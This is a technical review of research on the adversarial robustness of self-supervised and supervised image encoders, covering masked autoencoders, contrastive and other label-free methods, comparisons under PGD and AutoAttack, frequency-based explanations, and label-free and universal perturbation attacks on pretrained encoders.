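Masked autoencoders can use the same architecture as supervised networks and, unlike small autoencoders, are accurate enough to compete with them on ImageNet. Ordinary gradient attacks should also work reasonably well on masked autoencoders, because the one that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked had none of the extreme layers that hid weaknesses in other autoencoders.

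### Five vision transformers on ImageNet

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared five ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into 16-by-16-pixel patches. One was a supervised baseline. The other four were pretrained without labels, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on ImageNet's labels for 100 epochs (passes through the training images).

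Three of the four encoders were trained to predict hidden patches with the same 800-epoch recipe, and they differ mainly in their prediction targets. MAE predicts pixels. BEiT and PeCo predict a discrete code for each hidden patch, which a separate, previously trained network assigns from a large codebook. The fourth encoder, MoCo v3, is contrastive.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
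|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive) | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| BEiT (codes) | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| PeCo (codes) | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| MAE (pixels) | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

MAE had the lowest accuracy under PGD at both budgets, although it classified more clean images correctly than the supervised network. Two other iterative attacks gave the same result, and under the Carlini-Wagner attack at 1/255, MAE had 5.9% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for the supervised network. The hypothesis predicts the reverse for an encoder that learned by reconstructing pixels.

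Under PGD, the remaining label-free encoders did roughly as well as the supervised network or somewhat better. These differences shrink under AutoAttack. MoCo v3's lead falls from about six points to under two, and PeCo drops from five points ahead of the supervised network to two points behind it, so PGD had overstated PeCo's robustness. The budgets are also well below the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on ImageNet, 4/255. At a quarter of that, AutoAttack leaves every classifier with 0.4% accuracy or less. Pretraining therefore affects how small a perturbation is enough to fool these classifiers, but none of the five would withstand an attack at the usual budget.

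Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2, MAE kept 5.9% accuracy, the supervised network 13.7%, and the other three 15.9% to 20.9%. Under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.39, MAE and the supervised network were nearly equal, at 58.4% and 58.7%. But AutoAttack lowered accuracy far more with about half that budget, so this version of PGD was a weak test and its result is little evidence that the two networks are equally robust.

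### Do pixel targets make an encoder depend on fine detail?

Huang and colleagues blame the use of pixels as the prediction target. They argue that an encoder must use capacity on fine detail to predict pixels exactly, even though that detail does little to identify the object, whereas a code leaves much of it out. An image's low frequencies are its gradual changes in brightness and colour, while its medium and high frequencies hold edges, textures and noise. Adversarial perturbations of photographs consist largely of medium and high frequencies, so an encoder that depends on them should be easier to fool.

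Two measurements support the claim about dependence. First, the researchers kept only the low frequencies of a sample of ImageNet validation images, with cut-offs at various radii in the Fourier spectrum. MAE classified the filtered images less accurately than the supervised network and the other pretrained networks did. Second, they rewrote each image as a sum of cosine patterns (a discrete cosine transform) and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the strength of each pattern. MAE's gradient was relatively larger at medium and high frequencies.

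Neither measurement shows that this dependence makes the classifier fragile. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score gap with respect to the pixels and $U$ the cosine transform, which is orthonormal. The gradient with respect to the cosine patterns is then $Ug$, and

$$\|Ug\|_2=\|g\|_2 .$$

An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ can reduce the gap by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the gap, however $g$ is spread across frequencies. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the reduction depends on the sum of the absolute pixel gradients, which is nearly the same for slow and fast cosine patterns of equal amplitude. Moving a classifier's sensitivity from low to high frequencies would therefore not, on its own, bring the decision boundary any closer.

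Photographs contain much less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so the differences between classes at high frequencies are usually small too. A classifier that uses these differences has to give them large weights, like the weight on the third pixel in the three-pixel example, and a small perturbation can then reverse the differences. On this reading, fine detail is one place where non-robust features are common. A direct test would measure the gradient in each frequency band relative to the score gap, or confine the attack to one band at a time. Huang and colleagues report neither test, so the link between frequency and vulnerability remains a correlation across five networks.

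It is also unclear why a pixel loss should favour fine detail, since squared error favours the directions of greatest variance, which in photographs are mostly smooth. Part of the answer may be that MAE is trained to predict normalised pixels, with each hidden patch's mean subtracted and the result divided by the patch's standard deviation. This removes the lowest frequency and magnifies faint texture. Errors that are the same size relative to a patch's contrast then count equally. Without normalisation, they would count 400 times less in a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 0.01 than in a patch of fence with one of 0.2. Standardising the measurements had a similar effect on the linear autoencoder. Comparing MAEs trained with and without normalisation would show whether it affects them in the same way.

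### Changing the target

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the pretraining target while keeping the architecture. They added a perceptual loss to MAE pretraining. A small pretrained vision transformer processed both the original patches and the reconstruction, and the loss penalised differences between the two sets of features at four layers. After fine-tuning, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, slightly above the supervised network's 8.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with at most 0.4% for any of the original five models. Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.6% to 83.9%.

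The reconstruction target therefore affects how vulnerable the finished classifier is. It is unclear whether frequency is the reason, because the researchers do not report the low-pass and gradient tests for this encoder. The small transformer also complicates the comparison. If it had learned from labels, the additional loss would have brought class information into pretraining, and the gain in robustness would be evidence against the idea that keeping class information out is what protects an encoder.

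The defence named in the paper's title provides further evidence about frequency. The researchers sorted the training images into 1,000 clusters and used labels to learn one pattern for each cluster. At test time, the system adds the matching pattern to the image's spectrum and sums the classifier's scores for the original and altered images. MAE's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 69.3% with patterns at medium and high frequencies, but only to 2.6% with patterns at low and medium frequencies.

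That contrast fits the claim that MAE responds strongly to fine detail, but the size of the gain is misleading because the attack could not compute gradients through the step that chooses the pattern. When the researchers made that step differentiable, accuracy was 53.8% under PGD but 14.0% under AutoAttack, so PGD was missing many adversarial examples. The patterns may also help for a reason unrelated to frequency: a cluster often consists mainly of one class, and its pattern, learned from labels, can push the scores towards that class. The same defence raised the supervised network's accuracy under PGD from 8.8% to 45.0%, so the benefit is not limited to encoders with pixel targets.

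### A weakness in the last three layers

Huang and colleagues also measured how far an attack moves the features at each layer. The features of MAE, BEiT and PeCo moved by similar amounts through most of the network, but MAE's moved much further in the last three layers.

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning causes some of MAE's adversarial vulnerability. An encoder that learned to predict pixels is less suited to recognising classes than one that learned to predict codes, so fine-tuning on labels probably changes its last layers more. They add that common fine-tuning recipes use larger learning rates for MAE's pretrained layers than for those of BEiT or PeCo. Pixel prediction could even have produced a fairly stable encoder that fine-tuning then made fragile. Testing this requires freezing the encoder and training only a head.

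### The opposite order on CIFAR-10

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* includes such a comparison, although its main experiments test whether fragile features are useful to encoders with other training objectives. The researchers trained four encoders on ordinary CIFAR-10 images with no defence, froze them, added linear heads, and ran AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. One was a diffusion model, which learns to remove Gaussian noise of various strengths, so it is related to the denoising autoencoder.

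| Training | Architecture | Version of AutoAttack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | U-Net | randomised | 3.41% ± 0.32 |
| Masked (MAE) | tiny vision transformer | randomised | 2.33% ± 0.12 |
| Contrastive (SimCLR) | ResNet-18 | standard | 0.22% ± 0.03 |
| Supervised | ResNet-18 | standard | 0.00% ± 0.01 |

Here the two encoders trained by reconstruction did better, as the hypothesis predicts, though the researchers describe the advantage as slight. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, 2.33% is 233 images, compared with 22 for the contrastive encoder and none for the supervised one.

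The order also depends on the training images. The researchers repeated the experiment on images rebuilt from a supervised, adversarially trained network, using the method of Ilyas and colleagues. The supervised encoder then had the highest robust accuracy, at 3.52%, ahead of the masked encoder at 2.73%, the diffusion encoder at 2.54% and the contrastive one at 0.23%. Changing the training images shifted the supervised encoder's robust accuracy by more than three points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence about the effect of the training objective.

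### Why the two comparisons disagree

In both comparisons, the contrastive encoder was slightly more robust to AutoAttack than the supervised one. The masked autoencoder was the least robust encoder on ImageNet but much more robust than the supervised encoder on CIFAR-10.

Architecture alone could account for this. On CIFAR-10, both encoders that did better had a different architecture from the supervised one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of masking from that of using a transformer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* shows that architecture can reverse a ranking. It compares MoCo v3 with DINO, a label-free method in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Under PGD at a budget of 0.25/255, MoCo v3 kept 42.4% accuracy on ImageNet and DINO kept 25.7% when both used a ResNet-50. With vision transformers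 of similar size, MoCo v3 kept 33.4% and DINO 51.0%. Changing the architecture turned DINO's 17-point deficit into an 18-point lead, so a difference in architecture could easily produce the two-point lead on CIFAR-10.

The attacks also differed between encoders. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* used the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised models on both reconstruction encoders, because they process images with some randomness. That version averages gradients over repeated passes and runs only the two PGD variants, without FAB or the gradient-free Square Attack. Randomness makes gradients noisier and lets the predicted class of a borderline image vary between passes. Either effect could make a few per cent of images appear robust, an advantage that the encoders tested with the standard version did not have.

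Fine-tuning is a plausible cause, given how far the attack moved MAE's last layers on ImageNet. The study of MoCo v3 and DINO also found that an encoder's ranking under image-specific attacks on ImageNet hardly predicts its ranking after fine-tuning on other datasets. But neither comparison tested the same masked autoencoder both frozen and fine-tuned, so the contribution of fine-tuning is unknown.

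CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images lack most of the fine texture that a model would learn from reconstructing ImageNet pixels, so if the frequency explanation is right, pixel reconstruction should harm MAE's robustness less on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, which gives an attacker nine wrong classes to aim for instead of 999. The different budgets are a less likely cause than they seem, because the largest permitted perturbations have similar $\ell_2$ lengths, about 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget of 4/255 is eight times the ImageNet budget of 0.5/255, but a 224-by-224 ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

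The ImageNet comparison deserves more weight as evidence about finished classifiers, because it holds the architecture fixed and shows a large difference under several attacks. It provides less evidence about what pretraining alone does. The CIFAR-10 comparison keeps the encoders frozen after pretraining, but it varies the architecture and the attack along with the objective, and its differences are close to zero.

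### Seven label-free encoders that reconstruct nothing

If leaving out labels were enough to protect an encoder, label-free encoders trained without reconstruction should be protected too. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, published in 2025, compares seven label-free encoders with a supervised one. All eight are ResNet-50 networks with 23.5 million parameters, trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The researchers froze the encoders, attached linear heads, and then attacked them.

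All seven methods train a network to produce similar features for altered views of the same image. They differ in how they prevent the network from giving every image the same features. SimCLR and MoCo v3 push the features of different images apart. BYOL and DINO train one branch of the network to match another that changes more slowly. SwAV assigns images to clusters, while Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage features from duplicating one another.

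The study's main measure is accuracy averaged over 34 attacks, 18 of which compute a separate perturbation for each image. The other 16 use universal perturbations, each a single pattern added to every image. The table gives that average, the relative drop from clean accuracy in percent, and the results of 20-step PGD. The paper lists the PGD budgets as 0.25 and 1, which make sense only on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

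| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Average under attack | Relative fall | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% | 42.4% | 1.06% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% | 39.6% | 0.65% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% | 42.4% | 1.50% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% | 42.4% | 1.48% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% | 26.6% | 0.25% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% | 25.7% | 0.18% |
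| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% | 35.3% | 0.37% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% | 26.5% | 0.18% |

The researchers' conclusion that label-free encoders are generally more robust than the supervised one is too broad, even for the average. In relative terms, DINO only ties with the supervised network and SwAV does worse. In absolute terms, SimCLR is also behind, and its relative drop is smaller partly because its clean accuracy is low.

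The average is a poor measure of robustness because it depends on how many weak and strong attacks the researchers included, whereas a real attacker would use whichever one succeeds. Some of the attacks barely work, such as changing a single pixel, which leaves the supervised network with 73.3% accuracy. Others, such as Carlini and Wagner's, leave every encoder with less than 0.2%. AutoAttack also judges a model by whichever attack succeeds, but the study includes only one of its four components, Square Attack.

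Universal perturbations also account for much of the self-supervised encoders' apparent advantage. On the 18 image-specific attacks, the supervised network lost 59% of its clean accuracy, less than SimCLR (61%), SwAV (63%) or DINO (64%). On the universal attacks it lost 50%, the same as SwAV and more than any other encoder. One universal attack, which distorts a network's internal features without using labels, reduced the supervised network's accuracy to 9.4% but MoCo v3's only to 48.6%. Supervised training may well leave more weaknesses that many images share. But resistance to universal perturbations alone doesn't establish robustness, because an attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each image would use a universal one only if it worked best.

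The results were clearer under PGD, where MoCo v3, BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins did better than the supervised network and SimCLR, DINO and SwAV did worse in all five versions of the attack, which varied the budget, the norm and the number of steps. All seven encoders were trained without labels, so the absence of labels cannot explain why some did better than others. At a budget of 1/255, all eight classifiers were nearly always wrong, as the vision transformers of Huang and colleagues were under AutoAttack.

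### Augmentation and the projection head

Since the seven encoders share an architecture and a training set, the difference must come from how they were trained. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* investigates this by comparing three versions of MoCo. Accuracy under PGD at 0.25/255 rose from 17.9% for the first version to 24.0% for the second and 42.4% for the third, while clean accuracy rose from 60.6% to 67.7% and 74.6%.

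The second version of MoCo added a larger projection head, a small network placed between the encoder and the loss during pretraining and discarded afterwards. The researchers attribute most of the gain to this head, and they attribute the third version's gain mainly to another small network, called a prediction head. Both explanations are plausible, since such a network can adapt to some of what the loss requires, so that the encoder has to adapt less. But the second version also used stronger augmentation, meaning larger random changes to the views, and the third used larger batches, so comparing the versions does not isolate the effect of either head. The researchers also suggest that momentum, the slow updating of one branch of the network, contributes to robustness. But the first version already had momentum, and it lost 71% of its accuracy averaged over all attacks, more than any of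 the eight encoders in the main comparison.

Variants of BYOL give a better-controlled test of augmentation:

| BYOL variant | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.25/255 | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour distortion | 63.8% | 25.6% | 40% |
| Crops and colour changes only | 69.2% | 30.9% | 45% |
| All augmentations, batches of 128 | 69.7% | 35.3% | 51% |
| All augmentations, batches of 512 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 52% |
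| Standard | 74.6% | 39.6% | 53% |

The researchers judge that augmentation has a limited effect on image-specific attacks, because the average over all 18 moved little. The effect is clearer under PGD. The variant with only crops and colour changes and the full variant with batches of 128 have almost the same clean accuracy, but the full set of augmentations adds more than four points of robust accuracy. This comparison is close to the fair test described at the start, although the full variant used smaller batches.

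Augmentation could help by reducing the encoder's Jacobian in particular directions. For example, an encoder trained to produce the same features for two differently coloured versions of an image tends to respond less to colour changes. An attacker can still perturb the image in directions the augmentations don't cover, which may be why the benefit disappears at slightly larger perturbation budgets.

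Huang and colleagues likewise attribute MoCo v3's lead over the masked encoders to its strong augmentation, which masked pretraining doesn't need. The supervised baseline, the standard PyTorch ResNet-50, also had weaker augmentation: it was trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, without the heavy colour changes and blurring common in contrastive training. Some of the advantage of MoCo v3 or BYOL over supervised networks may therefore come from their augmentations, and a supervised network trained with the same ones could gain it too.

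Longer training did not make these encoders more fragile. SwAV's accuracy under PGD at 0.25/255 rose from 18.9% after 100 epochs to 26.5% after 800, and MoCo v3's rose from 37.9% after 100 epochs to 42.4% after 1,000. Clean accuracy also rose for both. A long-trained autoencoder may learn fragile low-variance directions because they help it reconstruct pixels, but these methods are not trained to reconstruct pixels.

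### Are contrastive encoders more vulnerable?

In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found contrastive encoders more sensitive to perturbations than supervised ones. They traced this to the way contrastive training spreads images evenly over a sphere in feature space, which they argue narrows the score gap. False negatives, which are pairs of images from the same class that the loss pushes apart because training uses no labels, contribute to the spread.

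The ImageNet results support them on SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. Under PGD at 0.25/255, it kept 26.6%, nearly nine points less than the supervised network. Averaged over 34 attacks, however, SimCLR's relative fall is slightly smaller than the supervised network's, so part of the conflict between the two studies comes from the choice of measure.

MoCo v3 is harder to reconcile with their account. It trains on the same type of contrastive loss as SimCLR and should have the same problem, yet it kept 42.4%. Avoiding negative pairs does not reliably help either. BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg use none and did well, but DINO and SwAV, which also do not push individual images apart, were about as vulnerable as SimCLR. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* therefore rejects a simple division between contrastive and non-contrastive methods. The paper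 also reports no meaningful correlation between robustness and the distances within and between classes for CIFAR-10 images.

If false negatives are important, the number of classes should matter. With equally common classes, about one in ten negative pairs is false on CIFAR-10, but only about one in a thousand on ImageNet. SimCLR's weakness on ImageNet suggests that either a small share of false negatives does lasting damage or something else in its training is responsible. Repeating the ImageNet test without false negatives, while keeping the projection head and augmentations fixed, would distinguish these possibilities.

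## Whether fragile features depend on the training objective

Nearly all the normally trained encoders compared so far failed under strong attacks, so training without labels does not remove every fragile feature. It may still change which fragile features an encoder uses. If a label-free encoder does not use the patterns that supervised networks rely on, perturbations computed on a supervised network should harm it less, even if an attacker who studies the encoder itself can find other patterns to exploit.

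### Training on a supervised network's features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* examines this with the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images. The method adjusts an unrelated image to match the original's features in a supervised network, then gives it the original's label. For the non-robust dataset, the researchers use a network with ordinary training and keep the rebuilt image within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 from the unrelated one. It still looks like the unrelated image, and only a faint pattern connects it to its label. For the robust dataset, they use an adversarially trained network and set no limit on the distance, so the rebuilt image acquires visible features of the original.

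They then trained four kinds of encoder on each dataset: a supervised ResNet, SimCLR, a masked autoencoder and a diffusion model. Each encoder received a linear head, trained on the same rebuilt images and their labels, and the researchers tested the result on unaltered images. Because the four methods differ in accuracy even on ordinary data, they compared each one with itself. For training objective $T$, the relative usefulness of a set of features is

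$$\mathrm{RU}_T=\frac{\text{test accuracy after training on the rebuilt images}}{\text{test accuracy after training on the original images}} .$$

The paper scores features by their lowest ratio among the four objectives. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 0.672 and 0.134. The supervised network did much better with non-robust features, reaching 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet, and the contrastive encoder reached 0.433 with them on CIFAR-10.

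The label-free encoders may still have learned something from these patterns, despite the low ratios. If an encoder reaches 80% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a ratio of 0.307 corresponds to about 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, an encoder that normally reaches 40% would score about 5%, roughly ten times the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes.

The test is also harder for label-free encoders. On the non-robust dataset, the labels agree only with the faint patterns, so supervised learning trains the network to use them. A label-free encoder pretrains without the labels and learns mostly from the visible content, which is unrelated to the label. The head then has to recover the faint patterns from whatever the encoder kept. On the robust dataset, the visible content matches the label. The experiment therefore shows, as premise 3 says, that label-free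 training does not amplify a supervised network's fragile patterns, but it is weaker evidence that those patterns are meaningless.

### Attacks moved from one objective to another

If different objectives lead encoders to use different fragile features, perturbations should transfer poorly between those encoders. The researchers computed perturbations on classifiers with supervised, contrastive, masked and diffusion encoders, using the cross-entropy loss from each encoder's own linear head, and tested each one on all the other classifiers. The supervised encoders were a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network. Perturbations transferred well among these three but poorly between encoders trained with different objectives, even when the supervised and contrastive encoders were both ResNets.

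The comparison between those two ResNets is the most informative. The masked encoder was a vision transformer and the diffusion encoder was a U-Net, but all three supervised networks were ordinary convolutional classifiers, so architecture may explain part of the poor transfer to and from the reconstruction encoders. Testing a supervised vision transformer would help separate the effect of architecture from that of the training objective.

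Changing the objective usually also changes the augmentation and the length of training. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the contrastive encoder for 2,000 epochs with heavy augmentation, and the supervised networks for 50 epochs with lighter augmentation. Augmentation alone can change what a network learns from the same images. When they trained supervised networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, adding random flips and crops raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49% under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The poor transfer may therefore come partly from the augmentation used in contrastive training.

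A related experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* kept the encoder fixed and changed only the loss that the attacker maximised. The classifier was 78.51% accurate without an attack. Perturbations that maximised the full contrastive loss, with its augmentations and projection head, reduced accuracy to 70.31%. When the attacker's loss omitted those two parts, accuracy fell to 59.76%. The simplest label-free attack, which only pushed the features away from their original position, reduced it to 33.20%. An attack on the supervised cross-entropy loss reduced it to 0.78%.

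The encoder stayed the same, so these differences can't come from different features. They show that an attack on a pretraining loss can fail while the encoder remains vulnerable. The contrastive loss measures similarity after the projection head, which the finished classifier doesn't use, so a perturbation can raise that loss without changing the class.

### Fragile features from label-free encoders

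The researchers also extracted non-robust features from the label-free encoders. For the contrastive encoder, they searched for a faint pattern whose features matched those of a real image. For the masked autoencoder, they searched for one that the model would reconstruct as the real image after random masking. They did the same for the diffusion model, but added noise instead of masking. They then trained all four kinds of encoder on the patterns. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the search started from random noise.

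| Source of the patterns | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive encoder | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked autoencoder | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion model | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each kind of encoder did best with patterns from its own kind, so label-free encoders have non-robust features. The contrastive encoder's patterns were by far the most useful. With them, another contrastive encoder classified 60% of test images correctly, but they helped other kinds of encoder little.

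The masked autoencoder's patterns fit the paper's account less well, since they were almost as useful to a contrastive encoder as to a masked one. But when the researchers started the search from real images instead of noise, the contrastive encoder scored 9.29% on these patterns, about the same as guessing.

The weak patterns from the masked autoencoder and the diffusion model could support the hypothesis, because they suggest that reconstruction encoders depend on fewer fragile patterns that predict the class. But the search may have worked badly. It had to make a model reconstruct a whole image from a faint pattern, and in the tests of Tabacof and colleagues, that took much larger perturbations than fooling a classifier.

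### Shortcuts or real patterns?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* concludes that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that work under one training objective and carry little real information. It compares them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so a network learns to connect it with a class.

Alternatively, the patterns may be real properties of the images, and each objective may lead an encoder to use different ones. The supervised results favour this reading. A supervised network trained on the non-robust dataset can classify unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain similar patterns that predict their true classes. A backdoor mark, by contrast, appears only where someone has put it. Transfer between supervised architectures also suggests that the patterns are more than an accident of one network.

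The disagreement is partly about definitions. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label in the data, whether or not a particular encoder responds to it. Under the newer paper's definition, a feature must be useful under every objective, so a single encoder that ignores it disqualifies it. Colour helps to tell a lemon from a lime, but it could fail this test because contrastive training with strong colour changes teaches an encoder to ignore it.

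The shortcut reading explains why people see only noise in these patterns, and why features that match human perception remain useful under all four objectives. One could test the two readings by taking a label-free encoder trained on ordinary images, fine-tuning it on the non-robust dataset, and evaluating it on unaltered images. If the encoder learned to use the patterns once it was trained with labels that matched them, its earlier failure would have come from the lack of labels, not of information. Under either reading, a supervised network would be a poor guide to a label-free encoder's weaknesses.

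### Attacks that need no labels

An attacker who has the encoder can work with its features alone. Petrov and Kwiatkowska adapt PGD by replacing the classification loss with a distance $d$ between features. The untargeted version moves the features away from their original position:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}\,d(f(x^t),f(x))\big)\Big).$$

The attack has to start at a random point near $x$. At $x$ itself, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient gives no direction to follow.

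The targeted version moves the features towards those of another image $x'$, by subtracting the gradient of $d(f(x^t),f(x'))$ instead. This is usually more dangerous to a classifier whose head the attacker has never seen. An untargeted attack may spend its budget moving the features in directions that the head ignores. A targeted attack brings them close to a point that the head already assigns to another class. If $m'$ is the lead of that class $k$ over the original class $y$ at $x'$, then with a linear head its lead at the perturbed image $\hat{x}$ is at least

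$$m'-\|w_k-w_y\|_2\,\|f(\hat{x})-f(x')\|_2 .$$

Once the altered image's features are close enough to the target image's, the classifier no longer predicts the original class. The attacker needs only an image of the desired class, not labels from the classifier's training set.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested the threat on pictures of cats and dogs. They perturbed one animal's picture until its features resembled the other's, then checked whether a linear head, which the attack had not used, changed its answer. Besides breakaway risk, which covers perturbations that push an image away from its own features, they measured overlap risk, which also needs no labels. It concerns two images that are each perturbed to resemble the other:

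$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(f(x),f(\hat{x}'))<d(f(x),f(\hat{x}))\big].$$

Here $\hat{x}'$ is $x'$ perturbed towards $x$, and $\hat{x}$ is $x$ perturbed towards $x'$. When the inequality holds, the encoder's representation of $x$ is more similar to that of $\hat{x}'$ than to that of $\hat{x}$.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Impersonation, 3 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
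|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 74.1% | 0.120% | 92.5% | 41.5% | 76.5% | 89.9% |
| SimCLR | 67.2% | 0.039% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 62.7% | 0.146% | 40.7% | 21.0% | 52.4% | 80.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.4% | 0.254% | 91.8% | 34.2% | 62.8% | 76.4% |
| AMDIM | 62.3% | 0.414% | 34.3% | 23.2% | 71.9% | 91.0% |
| MoCo v3 (transformer) | 68.6% | 0.230% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% |
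| MAE (transformer) | 71.8% | 0.238% | 19.8% | 12.5% | 43.2% | 83.9% |

The ranking depends on the measure. AMDIM, which matches features from different parts and views of an image, has a low overlap risk but the highest breakaway risk. MAE has the lowest breakaway risk according to the paper's text, but SimCLR and the supervised network have lower values in its tables.

Breakaway risk looks small because it compares the perturbed image with only one other image, chosen at random. At a risk of 0.2%, about two in every 1,000 other images would be closer to the perturbed image than the original is. A large collection is therefore almost certain to contain a closer image, and the original was the nearest neighbour in at most 0.1% of cases for every normally trained encoder.

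MAE's results support the hypothesis more than the earlier ImageNet comparison did. MAE had the lowest overlap risk, and after three steps, attacks succeeded less than a third as often against it as against the supervised network. Petrov and Kwiatkowska report a step size of 0.001, so three steps make a very small change, at most 0.003 per pixel from the attack's random starting point. After 50 steps, MAE's advantage over the supervised network had shrunk to six percentage points, and MoCo v2 and SimSiam did better than MAE.

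MAE used a large vision transformer, MoCo v3 used a small one, and the supervised baseline used a ResNet-50, so network size and type could account for part of MAE's lead. Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that the objective, rather than the architecture, determines robustness. The differences among their ResNet-50 encoders show that the objective matters, but they don't rule out an effect of architecture.

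These encoders were frozen, while Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned their masked autoencoder with labels. The reliance on fine detail that they found was also less apparent here. Removing high frequencies from the images lowered MAE's accuracy by 5.6 points and the supervised network's by 6.4. This fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning causes some of MAE's weakness, although the two studies used different models.

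### One perturbation for many classifiers

Engineers often download a public encoder and adapt it to their own task. An attacker can download the same encoder and prepare a perturbation before knowing what that task will be.

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compute one perturbation for all images. They choose $\delta$ to make the responses in the encoder's first layer as large as possible:

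$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le0.05}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f_1(x+\delta)\|_F^2 ,$$

where $f_1$ is the output of that layer. They target it because fine-tuning changes the early layers least. In their best version, they also optimise the perturbation on random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, so that it doesn't depend too closely on the pretraining photographs.

The attack was tested on ten classification tasks, with the encoders fine-tuned for each. The average error rate under attack was 72.20% for a SimCLR ResNet-101, 77.80% for a SimCLR ResNet-50 and 95.30% for a masked autoencoder. These rates include images that the classifiers would have misclassified without the attack, and the masked autoencoder also had a different architecture from the SimCLR models. Still, pretraining by pixel reconstruction gave no protection against this attack.

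How well an attack works on new tasks depends on which features it disrupts. On the ResNet-101, a standard universal perturbation, computed from labels with an ImageNet head, caused an error rate of 88.14% on ImageNet but 43.86% on the ten new tasks. The basic first-layer attack caused error rates of 37.44% on ImageNet and 66.95% on the new tasks. The label-based attack exploited directions that separate ImageNet classes, and many of those directions were unimportant to the new classifiers. The first-layer attack harmed whatever the later layers computed from the first layer's output.

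In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a generator network to produce a universal perturbation of at most 10/255. The generator's loss pushes features away from their original positions and rewards changes to high frequencies, which substitute for the missing labels. The attacker needs the encoder and some images, but not the pretraining data or the data for the final task.

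In one study, researchers attacked 14 kinds of ResNet-18 encoder, none trained by reconstruction. Averaged over four classification tasks and two sets of attack images, the attack success rate ranged from 61% to 88% for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 83% for those pretrained on ImageNet. One of the 14 kinds was trained by supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to decide which images should have similar features. It was the most vulnerable of the CIFAR-10 encoders and the least vulnerable of the ImageNet ones, so using labels had no consistent effect.

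Zhou and colleagues also found that their perturbations transferred between label-free methods and between pretraining datasets. This limits how far one can generalise from the poor transfer reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. Zhou and colleagues used a perturbation budget two and a half times larger than that paper's, and the methods they tested resemble one another more than contrastive learning resembles masking or diffusion. Still, a perturbation evidently doesn't have to match an encoder's exact training objective to harm it.

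*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) attacks vision transformers by lowering the average similarity between each patch's clean and perturbed features at the layer that appears most vulnerable. Its tests covered encoders pretrained with MAE, DINO and the supervised recipe AugReg, then fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Attacks succeeded more often when this similarity was lower, so an attacker can judge progress without access to the final classifier.

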